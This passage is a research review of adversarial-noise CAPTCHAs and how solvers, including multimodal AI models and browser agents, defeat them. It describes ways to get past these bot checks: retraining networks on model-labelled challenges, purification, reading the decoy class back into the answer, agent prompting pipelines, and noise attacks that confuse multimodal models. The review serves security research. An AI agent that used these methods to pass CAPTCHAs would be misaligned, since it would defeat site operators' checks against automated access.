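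*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) tests its purifier against a white-box attacker, who knows the whole defence, and a grey-box attacker, who has the classifying model's gradients but doesn't know about the purifier. A CAPTCHA maker is closer to the grey-box attacker but has less information, since the maker can't see the solver's model either.

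The maker can still guess the defence, as Zhang and colleagues did with filtering and thresholding. DiffPure is well known enough to be an obvious next guess. A perturbation may also withstand methods the maker never considered. DeepCAPTCHA's noise was built to withstand the median filter, but it also withstood six others.

But guessing a purifier takes much more computation than guessing a filter. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a weak purifier with only nine denoising steps took two days on two expensive data-centre graphics cards (A100s) for a small part of ImageNet. Even then, the defended network kept an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. An attacker who wants to fool one face-recognition system may need only a few images, but a CAPTCHA maker needs a constant supply of new ones and would have to repeat this computation for each batch.

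None of these purification experiments used CAPTCHAs. If a CAPTCHA maker used larger perturbations, a solver would have to add more noise to mask them, which would also erase more of the picture.

### A general model on perturbed reCAPTCHA pictures

Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, used projected gradient descent to add perturbations of at most 4/255 to pictures from reCAPTCHA. They computed the perturbations against a published solver built on YOLO, a family of fast recognition networks, and the solver's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 0%. They then showed the same pictures to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input and can name objects without training on the CAPTCHA. Its accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%.

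This model had no special protection against perturbations, but it was so different from the network for which Salman and Bicakci had computed them that the noise hardly transferred. The result provides little evidence about how the model would do against noise computed for it. But it does show that an operator could get past this perturbation by switching to a freely available model, without labels, purification or retraining.

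The general model takes 225 milliseconds per picture and YOLO takes 4, so Salman and Bicakci used the general model's answers as labels for adversarial training of YOLO. For comparison, they also trained YOLO with the true labels.

| Perturbed training pictures | Perturbed accuracy, model's labels | Perturbed accuracy, true labels | Clean accuracy, model's labels | Clean accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
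| 0 | 0% | 0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 897 | 47.8% | 57.4% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% | 73.1% | 77.7% |

About 1,800 pictures, which a solver would collect in roughly 200 puzzles, are enough for most of the recovery. However, accuracy on clean pictures falls by ten points. Salman and Bicakci attribute this loss to the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the last row suggests that about half of it comes from the general model's wrong labels. The perturbations on the test pictures were computed against the old network, so the results apply to a site that doesn't change its noise.

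Accuracy on single pictures also understates the danger to a site. Salman and Bicakci's full solver, which uses YOLO and falls back on the general model when YOLO's confidence is low, classified 85.4% of clean test pictures correctly. If errors were independent, it would pass only 24% of nine-picture challenges, but it solved 87.9% of 206 puzzles at the first attempt on Google's live demonstration page. The live task is easier because the solver only has to detect whether a picture shows, say, a bus, and the wrong pictures usually look nothing like one. A solver that classifies 75% of perturbed pictures correctly may therefore pass far more than the 7.5% of challenges (0.75⁹) expected if errors were independent.

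### What robust networks give up

Adversarially trained networks also do worse on clean photographs. The robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L classify 78.8% and 79.7% of them correctly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) lists 85.7% and 86.6% for ordinary networks of the same two designs, although the training and image sizes differed. An operator can avoid this loss by using an ordinary network for unperturbed challenges.

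The limit on perturbation size in adversarial training is a bigger problem. A network trained with a limit of 4/255 is not guaranteed to resist perturbations of 20/255, and a CAPTCHA maker can use any change that people tolerate. Adversarial training helped most solvers little against actual Robust Text CAPTCHA challenges, whose noise exceeded the training limit. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that leave the correct label unchanged.

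Geometric masks are a large change of this kind. Jabary and colleagues laid circles, squares and diamonds, similar to patterns they had found in hCaptcha's pictures, over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. On pictures reduced to CAPTCHA size, circles at 50% opacity lowered the accuracy of all five networks in their main comparison by at least 70 percentage points. RoBERTa-L, included because it was supposed to resist adversarial examples, fell from 93.6% to about 2.5%. Adding gradient-based noise generally made the masks less effective, so the visible pattern caused the drop in accuracy.

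The comparison included no adversarially trained networks, and Jabary and colleagues did not measure how well people could read the pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues later tested people on similar masks. Six people each classified 25 pictures at every opacity level, and the networks classified the full set. People and networks chose from the same ten classes.

| Reader | No mask | Opacity 64 of 255 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
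|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on another mask | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2-B, no training on masks | 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

In Zimmerli and colleagues' figures, the retrained ResNet-50 scores higher than people at opacities 64 and 96, so the figures don't support their conclusion that people are more robust at every opacity. People lead by six points at 128, but their score comes from only 150 answers, so the true gap could be about one to nine points.

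The network was retrained on ImageNet photographs, half of them covered at opacity 64 with a mask of a different shape from the one in the test. A solver's operator can make such training pictures without collecting any challenges from the site. The training carried over to new mask shapes, rotations and opacities, but much less well to new colours. A CAPTCHA maker could exploit this by changing the colours often, until operators started to train on random colours.

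DINOv2-B did almost as well without any preparation. It was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and only its final classification step needed labelled ones. Across 36 networks, Zimmerli and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the share of images misclassified because of masks and other visible changes. A mask that stops today's small solvers may therefore do little against a larger network that a solver's operator can download.

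### People and robust networks on the same images

Against an ordinary network, a CAPTCHA maker can use noise that people hardly notice. Fooling a robust network takes larger changes to the picture, and at some point people start to make mistakes too. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for that point on CIFAR-10 by collecting the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network with changes of at most 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify them.

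The three people got about 64% of these images right, roughly 25 percentage points less than on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four readers could still recognise the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

If people recognised every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, compared with 73.7% for the network. In a one-picture challenge, people would therefore meet Osadchy and colleagues' requirement of a 75% pass rate. But the network's success rate is about 50 times the 1.5% that they allow a solver. Stronger noise would lower the network's accuracy further, but people would also make more mistakes.

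This study was small and used tiny pictures, and people might cope better with the larger ones that a site would use. But its setup also favours the maker, because AutoAttack had full access to the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reported something similar for a robust classifier that examines each picture at several resolutions. Perturbations within 8/255 that fooled the classifier often also changed what people saw.

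Training alone won't soon close the remaining gap between models and people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people on CIFAR-10 with their kind of adversarial training would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics cards. But a solver only has to succeed more often than the site can tolerate, even if it does worse than people.

Robust networks still differ from people in ways that small perturbations don't reveal. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, such as whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched individual people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time on pictures made to separate it from another network, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched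 an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

These pictures show that a CAPTCHA maker can still find images that people read consistently and a particular robust network does not. The advantage shrinks when the solver uses a different network. Answers from seventeen robust networks not used to make the pictures matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Each question has only two possible answers, so a site would need seven of them to keep the success rate of random guessing below 1.5%. If those agreement rates applied to each question independently, people would pass all seven 23% of the time, and one of these networks 6% of the time.

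## 2022–2026: Cleaner noise, generated images and noise aimed at multimodal models

As recognition networks improved, CAPTCHA makers had to alter pictures more heavily to fool them, and people began to notice the noise. From 2022, some researchers looked for less visible changes, and others generated whole pictures instead of altering existing ones. Over the same years, general models of images and language became able to answer many kinds of puzzle without any training on them, so the noise now has to fool those models too.

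### Noise in the low frequencies

Terada, Vo Ngoc and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness and Visibility of Adversarial CAPTCHA Using Low-frequency Perturbation*, started from a weakness of DeepCAPTCHA: the repeated steps that help its noise survive filters also spoil the picture for people. Their method repeats the fast gradient sign method but never lets a pixel move more than a set amount from its original value. It also removes the finest waves from the noise:

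η̃ = F⁻¹(C(F(η)))

Here η is the noise, F is the Fourier transform, and C sets every coefficient above a cut-off frequency to zero. aCAPTCHA did the opposite and left the low frequencies unchanged. The broad waves that remain in Terada and colleagues' noise should be harder to filter out.

To test this, Terada and colleagues perturbed 10,000 pictures from each of two collections and applied a median filter. The table shows the share of pictures that fooled the network both before and after filtering.

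| Pictures | DeepCAPTCHA's noise | Low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 79.72% | 81.29% |
| Photographs | 81.62% | 82.10% |

The gain on photographs is 48 pictures in 10,000 and could easily be chance. It may be so small because of the cut-off frequency, which Terada and colleagues set at 102 for photographs 224 pixels wide, where the highest possible frequency is 112. If the method keeps frequencies up to 102, most of the noise passes through unchanged.

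These percentages also combine two kinds of failure. A CAPTCHA maker can discard a picture it failed to perturb, but a solver gets through if a filter restores the right label. If filtering accounts for most of the remaining 18% of photographs, the scheme is far from the 1.5% limit.

Terada and colleagues asked 16 students to rate the quality of original and perturbed pictures on a 100-point scale. Low-frequency noise lowered the ratings of photographs by 22.0 points and DeepCAPTCHA's noise by 24.7, a small difference for so few raters. In an online survey of 250 people, the new scheme scored 40.7 on a standard workload questionnaire, about the same as reCAPTCHA (39.8) and better than an older distorted-text scheme (54.0). The questionnaire measures how demanding people find a task, not how often they solve it.

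The puzzle's layout may matter more than its frequencies. Terada and colleagues also perturb the answer pictures, so an operator can't simply store the classes of clean answers, as one could with DeepCAPTCHA.

### Keeping the size of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly affect the network's answer. Litman and Hajaj therefore keep the gradient's magnitudes and divide them by the largest one:

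N = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, d) / max |∇ₓJ(θ, x, d)|

where d is the decoy class. The most influential pixel gets a value of 1 or −1, and the others get proportionally less. Suppose that the gradient at four pixels is 0.8, −0.4, 0.04 and −0.008. Then N is 1, −0.5, 0.05 and −0.01, so the last two pixels barely change.

This noise looks cleaner but is easier to remove. The median filter had a success rate of 14.07 against it, presumably in percent, compared with 3.97 against the sign method. A likely reason is that the large changes now sit at scattered pixels with nearly unchanged neighbours, and a median filter is good at removing isolated specks. Litman and Hajaj respond with a second term that spreads some noise over the weak pixels:

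S = sign(N) − N

x′ = x − (ε·N + εₛ·S)

With ε = 0.02 and εₛ = 0.005, the four pixels in the example change by 0.02, 0.0125, 0.0058 and 0.0052, whereas the sign method would change each by 0.02. The filter's success rate falls to 3.07.

The combined formula blends the two methods, giving the pure gradient when εₛ is zero and the sign method when εₛ equals ε. Most of the improvement from 14.07 to 3.07 therefore comes from moving back towards the sign method, which already reached 3.97.

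The improvement still matters to a site. A solver that guesses when no picture fits the network's label would pass DeepCAPTCHA's two challenges about 4.5% of the time with a filter success rate of 14.07%, and 1.2% of the time with a rate of 3.07%. The second result is just below the 1.5% limit.

### Decoys that point back to the answer

The choice of decoy also affects how much noise a picture needs. In an example from Litman and Hajaj, making a network label a Shetland sheepdog as a sea lion took 175 steps and a noise strength of 0.145, while making it label the dog as a hognose snake took 76 steps and a strength of 0.025. They propose two ways to find decoys that make a network easy to fool.

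One way to choose the decoy class is to use a table of classes that the network tends to confuse. To build theirs, Litman and Hajaj ran a classifier on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs of each class, and recorded its five most probable labels for every photograph. For each class, they then listed the 20 labels that appeared most often and used the tenth as the decoy. The other way is to rank the classes by probability for each photograph separately and take, for example, the tenth class after the true one.

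The next table gives the size of the noise, measured by L2, for four networks.

| Network | Sign method, random decoy | Magnitudes kept, random decoy | Magnitudes kept, decoy from the table | Magnitudes kept, decoy from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 24.05 | 16.96 | 12.44 | 14.07 |
| ResNet50 | 32.88 | 21.63 | 17.08 | 18.92 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 67.70 | 47.17 | 35.44 | 39.02 |
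| ViT-B/16 | 42.71 | 31.54 | 24.79 | 26.91 |

Together, the two changes nearly halve the noise. However, DeepCAPTCHA chose its decoys at random so that they wouldn't hint at the answer, while the table of confusions gives a strong hint by assigning each class a single decoy. An operator can compute the same table from public photographs and use it to look up the class from the decoy. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 possible decoys, each decoy is assigned to about one class on average. Litman and Hajaj print the first ten entries for twelve of the classes, and no two of the twelve have the same tenth entry.

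A solver would thus run the maker's network on the challenge, note the decoy, and click on the picture whose class is paired with that decoy in the table. A stronger perturbation wouldn't prevent this, since the solver uses the wrong label as its clue. The attack requires a network that outputs the intended decoy, but DeepCAPTCHA assumes that the operator knows the maker's network.

Choosing at random among all 20 labels would not fix this, because the solver could look for a picture whose list contains the decoy. If the lists are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, a wrong picture's list contains the decoy about 2% of the time, and none of the eleven wrong pictures matches in about 80% of challenges (0.98¹¹). Litman and Hajaj report no test of such a solver.

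### Five phases of retraining

Litman and Hajaj also retrained MobileNetV2 in five phases, adding 10,000 newly perturbed images in each. After every phase, they counted how many steps it took to fool the retrained network.

| Choice of decoy | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.87 | 45.98 | 51.47 | 53 | 62.22 |
| From the table of confusions | 38 | 33.23 | 39.71 | 45.78 | 44.52 |
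| From the photograph | 21.3 | 24.39 | 23.45 | 23.97 | 23.77 |

They conclude that decoys chosen from the photograph stay effective as the network becomes more robust. But they measured the maker's workload when the maker had access to the retrained network and its gradient, which a real solver's operator keeps private.

A site's operator needs to know how often the retrained network correctly labels challenges made without access to it, and the step counts don't measure this. A network could correctly label nearly all the images from earlier phases, and someone with its parameters could still fool it in only 24 steps.

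Retraining may have had a large effect even where the step count stayed steady. Before retraining, the sign method needed an average of 2.11 steps to fool MobileNetV2 with a decoy from the photograph, and after the first phase it needed 21.3. If the settings were the same, one phase of retraining meant the attack needed about ten times as many steps. Otherwise, the figures include no baseline for measuring the effect of retraining.

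Cleaner noise could also transfer less well to other networks, as the smallest perturbations did in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment. Litman and Hajaj compute the noise on the network it has to fool, so their results can't show whether halving the noise makes the CAPTCHA weaker against unknown solvers. They also didn't test the pictures on people, and infer from the smaller distortion that they stay easy to solve.

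### Pictures generated to be misread

An operator might find the clean original of a perturbed photograph on the web. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating the image from a description. The paper's earlier title, *Unsourced Adversarial CAPTCHA*, refers to the lack of a source photograph. The maker also knows the right answer from the start, which isn't certain with DeepCAPTCHA's unlabelled photographs.

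For solvers that the maker can't inspect, the method works as follows:

1. A language model expands a class name into a sentence, such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl". A single word often led the image generator to draw the wrong thing.
2. A diffusion model starts to turn random noise into a picture of that sentence. CLIP, a public model that scores how well a picture matches a text, guides the early steps.
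3. At each later step, the maker averages the class probabilities from three known classifiers and uses their gradient to steer the unfinished picture towards wrong labels.
4. The process stops when the target classifier no longer gives the right label.

The diffusion model keeps two linked versions of the unfinished picture, u and v, each of which helps to correct errors in the other. After the classifiers' gradient has adjusted both, the maker merges them:

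z = α·u + (1 − α)·v

The misleading features are therefore part of the picture's shapes and textures rather than a thin layer of noise on top. (The description says that the method steers towards both a target class and the second most probable class. The printed formula has a minus sign that would push the picture away from the latter.)

Du and colleagues tested the pictures on seven classifiers, including ResNet50, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, with five sets of three known models. Classifiers outside each set mislabelled 95.4% to 99.4% of the pictures. Du and colleagues also tried four defences on pictures made with ResNet50 as the baseline. The table includes AdvDiff, the best of the earlier image generators in their test, for comparison.

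| Defence | AdvDiff still fools the network | Du and colleagues' pictures still fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to purify images (NRP) | 74.2% | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding | 56.8% | 97.1% |
| Added random noise (randomised smoothing) | 82.8% | 100% |
| Denoiser guided by a classifier (HGD) | 53.8% | 95.7% |

These defences do badly, probably because they try to recover a clean image from a perturbed one, and here no clean image ever existed. But all four date from 2017 to 2020, and the test did not include diffusion purification, which redraws more of the picture.

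The results against "unknown" classifiers have a more serious problem. According to the pseudocode, the fourth step checks the target classifier and continues until that classifier is wrong. The maker therefore needs the target's answer after every step, though not its gradient. A site can't get those answers from a bot's private solver, so these success rates don't measure transfer to a solver the maker has never seen.

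A simpler version of the method gives a better indication because it checks only the substitute model. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, its pictures made other networks give the chosen wrong label between 61.3% (EfficientNet-B7) and 89.3% (MobileNetV2) of the time. These rates are much higher than those of most older methods in the comparison, but still too low for a CAPTCHA. The exact solver success rates remain unknown, since a network that doesn't give the chosen wrong label may still give a different wrong one.

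Du and colleagues describe the pictures as indistinguishable from clean ones but report no test on people. Their method uses CLIP to keep each picture close to its description, and they judge quality by CLIP's score for that match. If CLIP still recognises a goldfish in the picture, an operator could download CLIP, score the picture against the name of each possible answer, and choose the highest. Du and colleagues did not test CLIP or any other multimodal model as a solver, nor did they retrain a classifier on the generated pictures.

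### Puzzles that multimodal models already solve

A multimodal model, such as the one in Salman and Bicakci's test, needs only a screenshot of the challenge and the site's instructions. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven configurations of such models on 378 puzzles of 18 types: GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 2025) with and without its reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and the open model Qwen3-VL.

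Given only the instructions written for people, the models solved 42.3% of the puzzles on average, and GPT-5 solved 59.4%. Prompts tailored to each puzzle type raised these rates by only about one percentage point. The average success rate was above 40% on eleven puzzle types, including recognising objects, matching images and tracing a route. GPT-5 solved over 95% of the puzzles that ask visitors to pick out an animal.

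The average was below 20% on six types. The table gives GPT-5's results on these with tailored prompts. The middle column assumes independent attempts, and the last comes from a separate experiment in which GPT-5 remembered its failed attempts.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Within three attempts, calculated | Within three attempts, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click icons in a given order | 10% | 27.1% | 20% |
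| Add up the numbers on dice | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Select the squares that contain an object | 30% | 65.7% | 40% |
| Click the largest area | 20% | 48.8% | 40% |
| Mark the end of a path | 15% | 38.6% | 20% |
| Rotate a picture to match another | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The test with memory had only five rounds per type, so 20% means one success. GPT-5 often described the right procedure but clicked in the wrong place. In one path puzzle, it explained how to follow the green line and then clicked more than 700 pixels from its end.

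Wang and colleagues count a puzzle type as broken when the models' average success rate is above 40%, but even the 10% rate for clicking icons in order would count as a break under every threshold used elsewhere in the CAPTCHA literature. The two 0% results come from about 20 puzzles each, so the true rates could still be 10%. In a supplementary test, seven models made a total of 140 attempts at 20 puzzles that required counting holes and failed every time, which is slightly better evidence that a puzzle is hard.

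Wang and colleagues recommend changing the task instead of adding noise. They replaced the animal puzzle with one that asks visitors to click on each of the animal's visible eyes, to within 15 pixels. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 23.3% of the puzzles and Qwen3-VL solved 20.0%. A solver's operator can choose whichever model does best. Wang and colleagues argue that people find eyes easy to point to, but they give no human success rate for the new puzzle.

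### Text, sliders and a model with extra training

In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 20 puzzle types. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, on each type. The table gives some of the success rates within two attempts.

| Puzzle | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted word | 92.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 88.5% |
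| Pictures in a 3×3 grid | 78.0% | 82.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Letters in a given order | 84.0% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| Classic character string | 4.5% | 14.0% | 32.5% | 93.0% |
| Sliding block | 22.0% | 23.0% | 36.5% | 98.0% |
| Arithmetic selection | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 95.5% |
| Jigsaw with swapped pieces | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

Training greatly improved performance on puzzles that consist mainly of recognition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 2.0% to 98.5% on distorted words, surpassing people, but hardly improved on jigsaws.

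The low scores on classic character strings are surprising, because small networks trained for particular text schemes had passed 90% on several of them by 2022. General models are therefore not always the best solvers. They may score higher on words than on strings because their training on language helps them guess a word when one letter is unclear.

Perturbed handwriting shows a similar pattern. Alrasheed and Alsuhibany (2025), in *Enhancing Security of Online Interfaces*, added several kinds of noise to 60 synthetic images of Arabic handwriting and tested Google's Vision service on them. The saliency map attack (JSMA) worked best. It left 30% of the meaningless words completely unrecognised but only 6.66% of the real words, which is nine and two images out of 30. People read 75.6% and 90.6% correctly. Real words therefore helped both people and the program. "Completely unrecognised" is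 a stricter criterion than a wrong answer, so the service probably failed more challenges than these figures suggest. (The paper lists immutable adversarial noise among its methods, but the pseudocode only adds scaled random noise, so this is not a test of DeepCAPTCHA's technique.)

### Better use of the same models

A multimodal model's success rate also depends on the program around it. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) makes the model write an exact list of the objects in a puzzle and a rough text diagram of their positions before it chooses an action. The program then enlarges uncertain parts of the picture. It also shifts, mirrors or recolours the puzzle, adjusts the instructions to match, and checks whether the model still chooses the same action.

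| Model | Ordinary browser agent | CaptchaAgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 45.8% |

These rates cover 225 puzzles of 20 types. The list and diagram account for much of the gain. Without them, Gemini's rate falls to 29.2%. Counting dice, marking the end of a path and clicking in order remained difficult, as in Wang and colleagues' tests.

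Sun and colleagues used models from 2025, so their figures show how much a better procedure adds, not what the newest models can do. They also didn't perturb the puzzles. On perturbed puzzles, the shifts and colour changes might weaken noise that depends on exact pixel positions, but they would also have to keep the puzzle readable to the model.

Sun and colleagues spent about 7 cents per puzzle on calls to the models. In *COGNITION*, Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 costs less than 10 cents per success on the easier puzzles, and cite prices of 0.5 to 2 cents for human solving services. An operator might therefore still pay people, or use a multimodal model to label examples for a cheaper network, as Salman and Bicakci did.

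### Making a model unsure of its next word

Salman and Bicakci computed their noise on a small recognition network, but a CAPTCHA maker could compute it on multimodal models instead. Hoscilowicz and Janicki do this in *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025). They try to make the model's prediction of the next word in its reply as uncertain as possible, rather than push it toward a particular wrong answer.

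A multimodal model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each position, it gives every possible token a probability p(v). The entropy

H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

measures how evenly these probabilities are spread. If one token has a probability of 0.94 and three others have 0.02 each, the entropy is 0.29 with natural logarithms. If all four have 0.25, it rises to 1.39. The task is to

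maximise over δ the average of H(pⱼ(x + δ, t)) over all substitute models j

where x is the image, t is a fixed question such as "Describe this image.", and no pixel may change by more than ε. Hoscilowicz and Janicki use only the 50 most probable tokens, take 50 steps of projected gradient descent, and compute the noise on four open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families.

They perturbed a website screenshot and compared the entropy with that for the clean screenshot or random noise, whichever was higher. The table gives the average ratio for the best setting in each case.

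| Test | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The four models used to compute the noise | 2.30 | 5.08 |
| A model from a family not used to compute it | 1.13 | 1.65 |

An ε of 0.01 allows changes of about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, which people can't see. An ε of 1.0 allows any pixel to take any value. Even at 1.0, the noise raised an unseen model's entropy by only 65% on average. Entropy on clean images was below 0.6, so an increase of that size usually leaves it around 1 or less, far below the maximum of 3.9 for 50 equally probable tokens. Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because the most probable token may stay the same.

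Hoscilowicz and Janicki then tested perturbed images on commercial models through a public model-comparison site. At ε = 1.0, GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro each described something unrelated for at least one image. GPT-5.1 described a football match. Grok 4 treated the image as an attempt to bypass its safety rules and refused to answer, and Gemini 3.0 described it as corrupted static or noise. At ε = 0.01, every commercial model accurately described the website in the original image.

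Only the unlimited noise transferred, and it is a poor basis for a CAPTCHA because it may destroy the original picture for people too. Gemini's description may be close to what a person would see. If people can't read the picture either, a model describing a football match that isn't there doesn't show that people would do better.

### A patch that is called a CAPTCHA

Hoscilowicz and Janicki propose avoiding this problem by placing a square of unlimited noise on a web page and leaving the rest unchanged. People ignore the square and read the page, while the noise disrupts a model processing a screenshot of it. They call this an "Adversarial CAPTCHA", though unlike other schemes in the literature, it doesn't give visitors a puzzle to solve, so the site has no answer to grade.

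In the experiment, the square was 224 pixels wide and covered about 9% of a 1,024 × 576-pixel page. With the best setting, it raised the entropy of the four models by an average factor of 3.05. The factor ranged from 4.43 for Qwen2.5-VL to 1.17 for LLaVA-1.6. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL replied that it couldn't see any image.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested the square only on the models for which they had computed it. The noise that succeeded against commercial models covered the whole image, so those results don't show that a square would stop them. An agent could cover the conspicuous square before passing the screenshot to the model, or read the page's text from its code. A CAPTCHA maker could prevent the covering by putting the noise over something the visitor needs to see, but people would then have to see through it too.

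### Has anyone tested the newest models?

None of these studies tested perturbed challenges on the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models they tested on adversarial noise were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 and Grok 4, all from 2025, and the task was to describe a website. The larger comparisons of puzzle types used unperturbed puzzles.

Results on older models don't show whether adversarial noise works against multimodal models. Multimodal models can be vulnerable when the person making the noise has their parameters. In an example from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), noise of at most 8/255 made a model describe a baseball player as a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. Versions with adversarial training still described a baseball player. But CAPTCHA makers don't have the parameters of commercial models, and the noise that failed to transfer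 in Hoscilowicz and Janicki's test was much weaker than 8/255.

That test also left out the noise levels that matter most to a CAPTCHA maker. It compared changes of at most 1% of the brightness range with changes of any size, while Robust Text CAPTCHA allowed changes of up to 10% and people could still read it. A fairer test of whether perturbations still work against general solvers would compute noise of about that strength on several large multimodal models and add it to a puzzle that people can solve.

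## Why a solver that moves second can undo a perturbation

Even if noise of that strength fooled today's multimodal models, solver operators would see the perturbed challenges and could adapt to them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong et al., 2021) argues that this order of moves favours whoever trains the model, because the person who perturbs an image has to commit to one perturbation and the trainer can then pick a method that withstands it. The argument is close to conclusive for the paper's own subject, photographs that people alter to avoid face recognition. It is weaker for CAPTCHAs, because the maker can send out a different image every time.

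### The premises

For a CAPTCHA, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once the site has served a challenge, the maker can't change it.
2. The operator can choose or train a solver after seeing the challenge.
3. People can read the challenge, so the operator can pay them for correct labels.
4. A challenge that people can read contains enough information for some model to read it.
5. A solver that has learned to read old challenges can also read new ones.

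If all five conditions hold, a perturbation works only until the operator has collected and trained on enough challenges. The fifth is easy to overlook but necessary, because reading an expired challenge does not give access to the site.

In most attacks on recognition systems, the order is reversed, and the model's owner has to commit before the attacker computes the perturbation. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this order favours the attacker.

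A solver's operator also has an easier task than someone trying to build a generally robust network. Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations that an attacker computes against that same network. An operator only has to handle the perturbations already in the collected images, which don't change as the solver improves.

A model that can read the challenge must exist in principle. People turn the image x′ into an answer, so their reading is one possible rule g for getting from images to answers, and the best possible rule does at least as well:

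max over g of P(g(x′) = y) ≥ P(a person answers y)

where y is the correct answer. This doesn't show that anyone can train such a model at a reasonable price. People passed 85.5% of advCAPTCHA's challenges on the live site, while the solver in the offline test passed only 43% after training on 100,000 examples. The gap can be far wider when the task itself is hard. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8% of a set of interactive puzzles, and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 5.9%. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that "people can do it" doesn't imply "an available model can".

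Perturbed text and photographs are less safe than those puzzles because perturbed images only require recognition. The solver also doesn't have to be as accurate as people. A 43% success rate is half of what people achieve, but it is nearly 30 times the limit that Osadchy and colleagues set.

### What a time limit can stop

A site can refuse any answer that arrives after a minute or two. On the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, people took 31 seconds on average, while models that reason at length could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single puzzle. A five-minute limit would stop those models and inconvenience few people.

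Recognition is much faster. Wang and colleagues found that multimodal models take tens of seconds on the puzzle types they already solve, and a small network trained for one scheme answers in a fraction of a second. Human solving services usually take between ten seconds and a little over a minute. A time limit short enough to exclude them would also exclude many visitors.

More importantly, the time limit doesn't apply to training. An operator can save the image, let the challenge expire, and have someone label the saved copy the next day. The operator loses only the site's confirmation that the label is right.

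An operator can prepare several networks and purifiers in advance, but the site accepts only one answer per challenge, so the operator has to choose which network to use. Past results can guide that choice. If one network passes 5% of challenges and another passes 20%, a hundred attempts with each will almost always identify the better one.

### Renewing the perturbation

The maker's best reply is to change the perturbation often, so that training on old challenges helps a solver less with new ones. In an offline test by Shi, Ji and colleagues, retraining raised the solver's success rate by 36 percentage points, but only six points of that gain remained after the maker's next update, because most of what the solver had learned was specific to the old perturbation.

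The solver's operator keeps every challenge from earlier rounds, and a solver trained on ten different perturbations might handle the eleventh better than one trained on a single perturbation. Zimmerli and colleagues found that training on geometric masks carried over well to new shapes but much less well to new colours. The CAPTCHA maker therefore has to change something the solver hasn't learned to ignore, while keeping the text or picture readable.

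Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a possible way to hinder the side that moves second, which is to make each user's perturbation depend on secret randomness, so that learning to resist one user's perturbation wouldn't help with another's. They call designing such a method an open problem. A CAPTCHA maker could try something similar by picking the substitute model at random for each challenge, and von Ahn and colleagues' definition allows random choices to stay secret. But an operator who collects real challenges also collects examples of all these choices, so the randomness would probably increase the number of labels the operator needs without making them useless.

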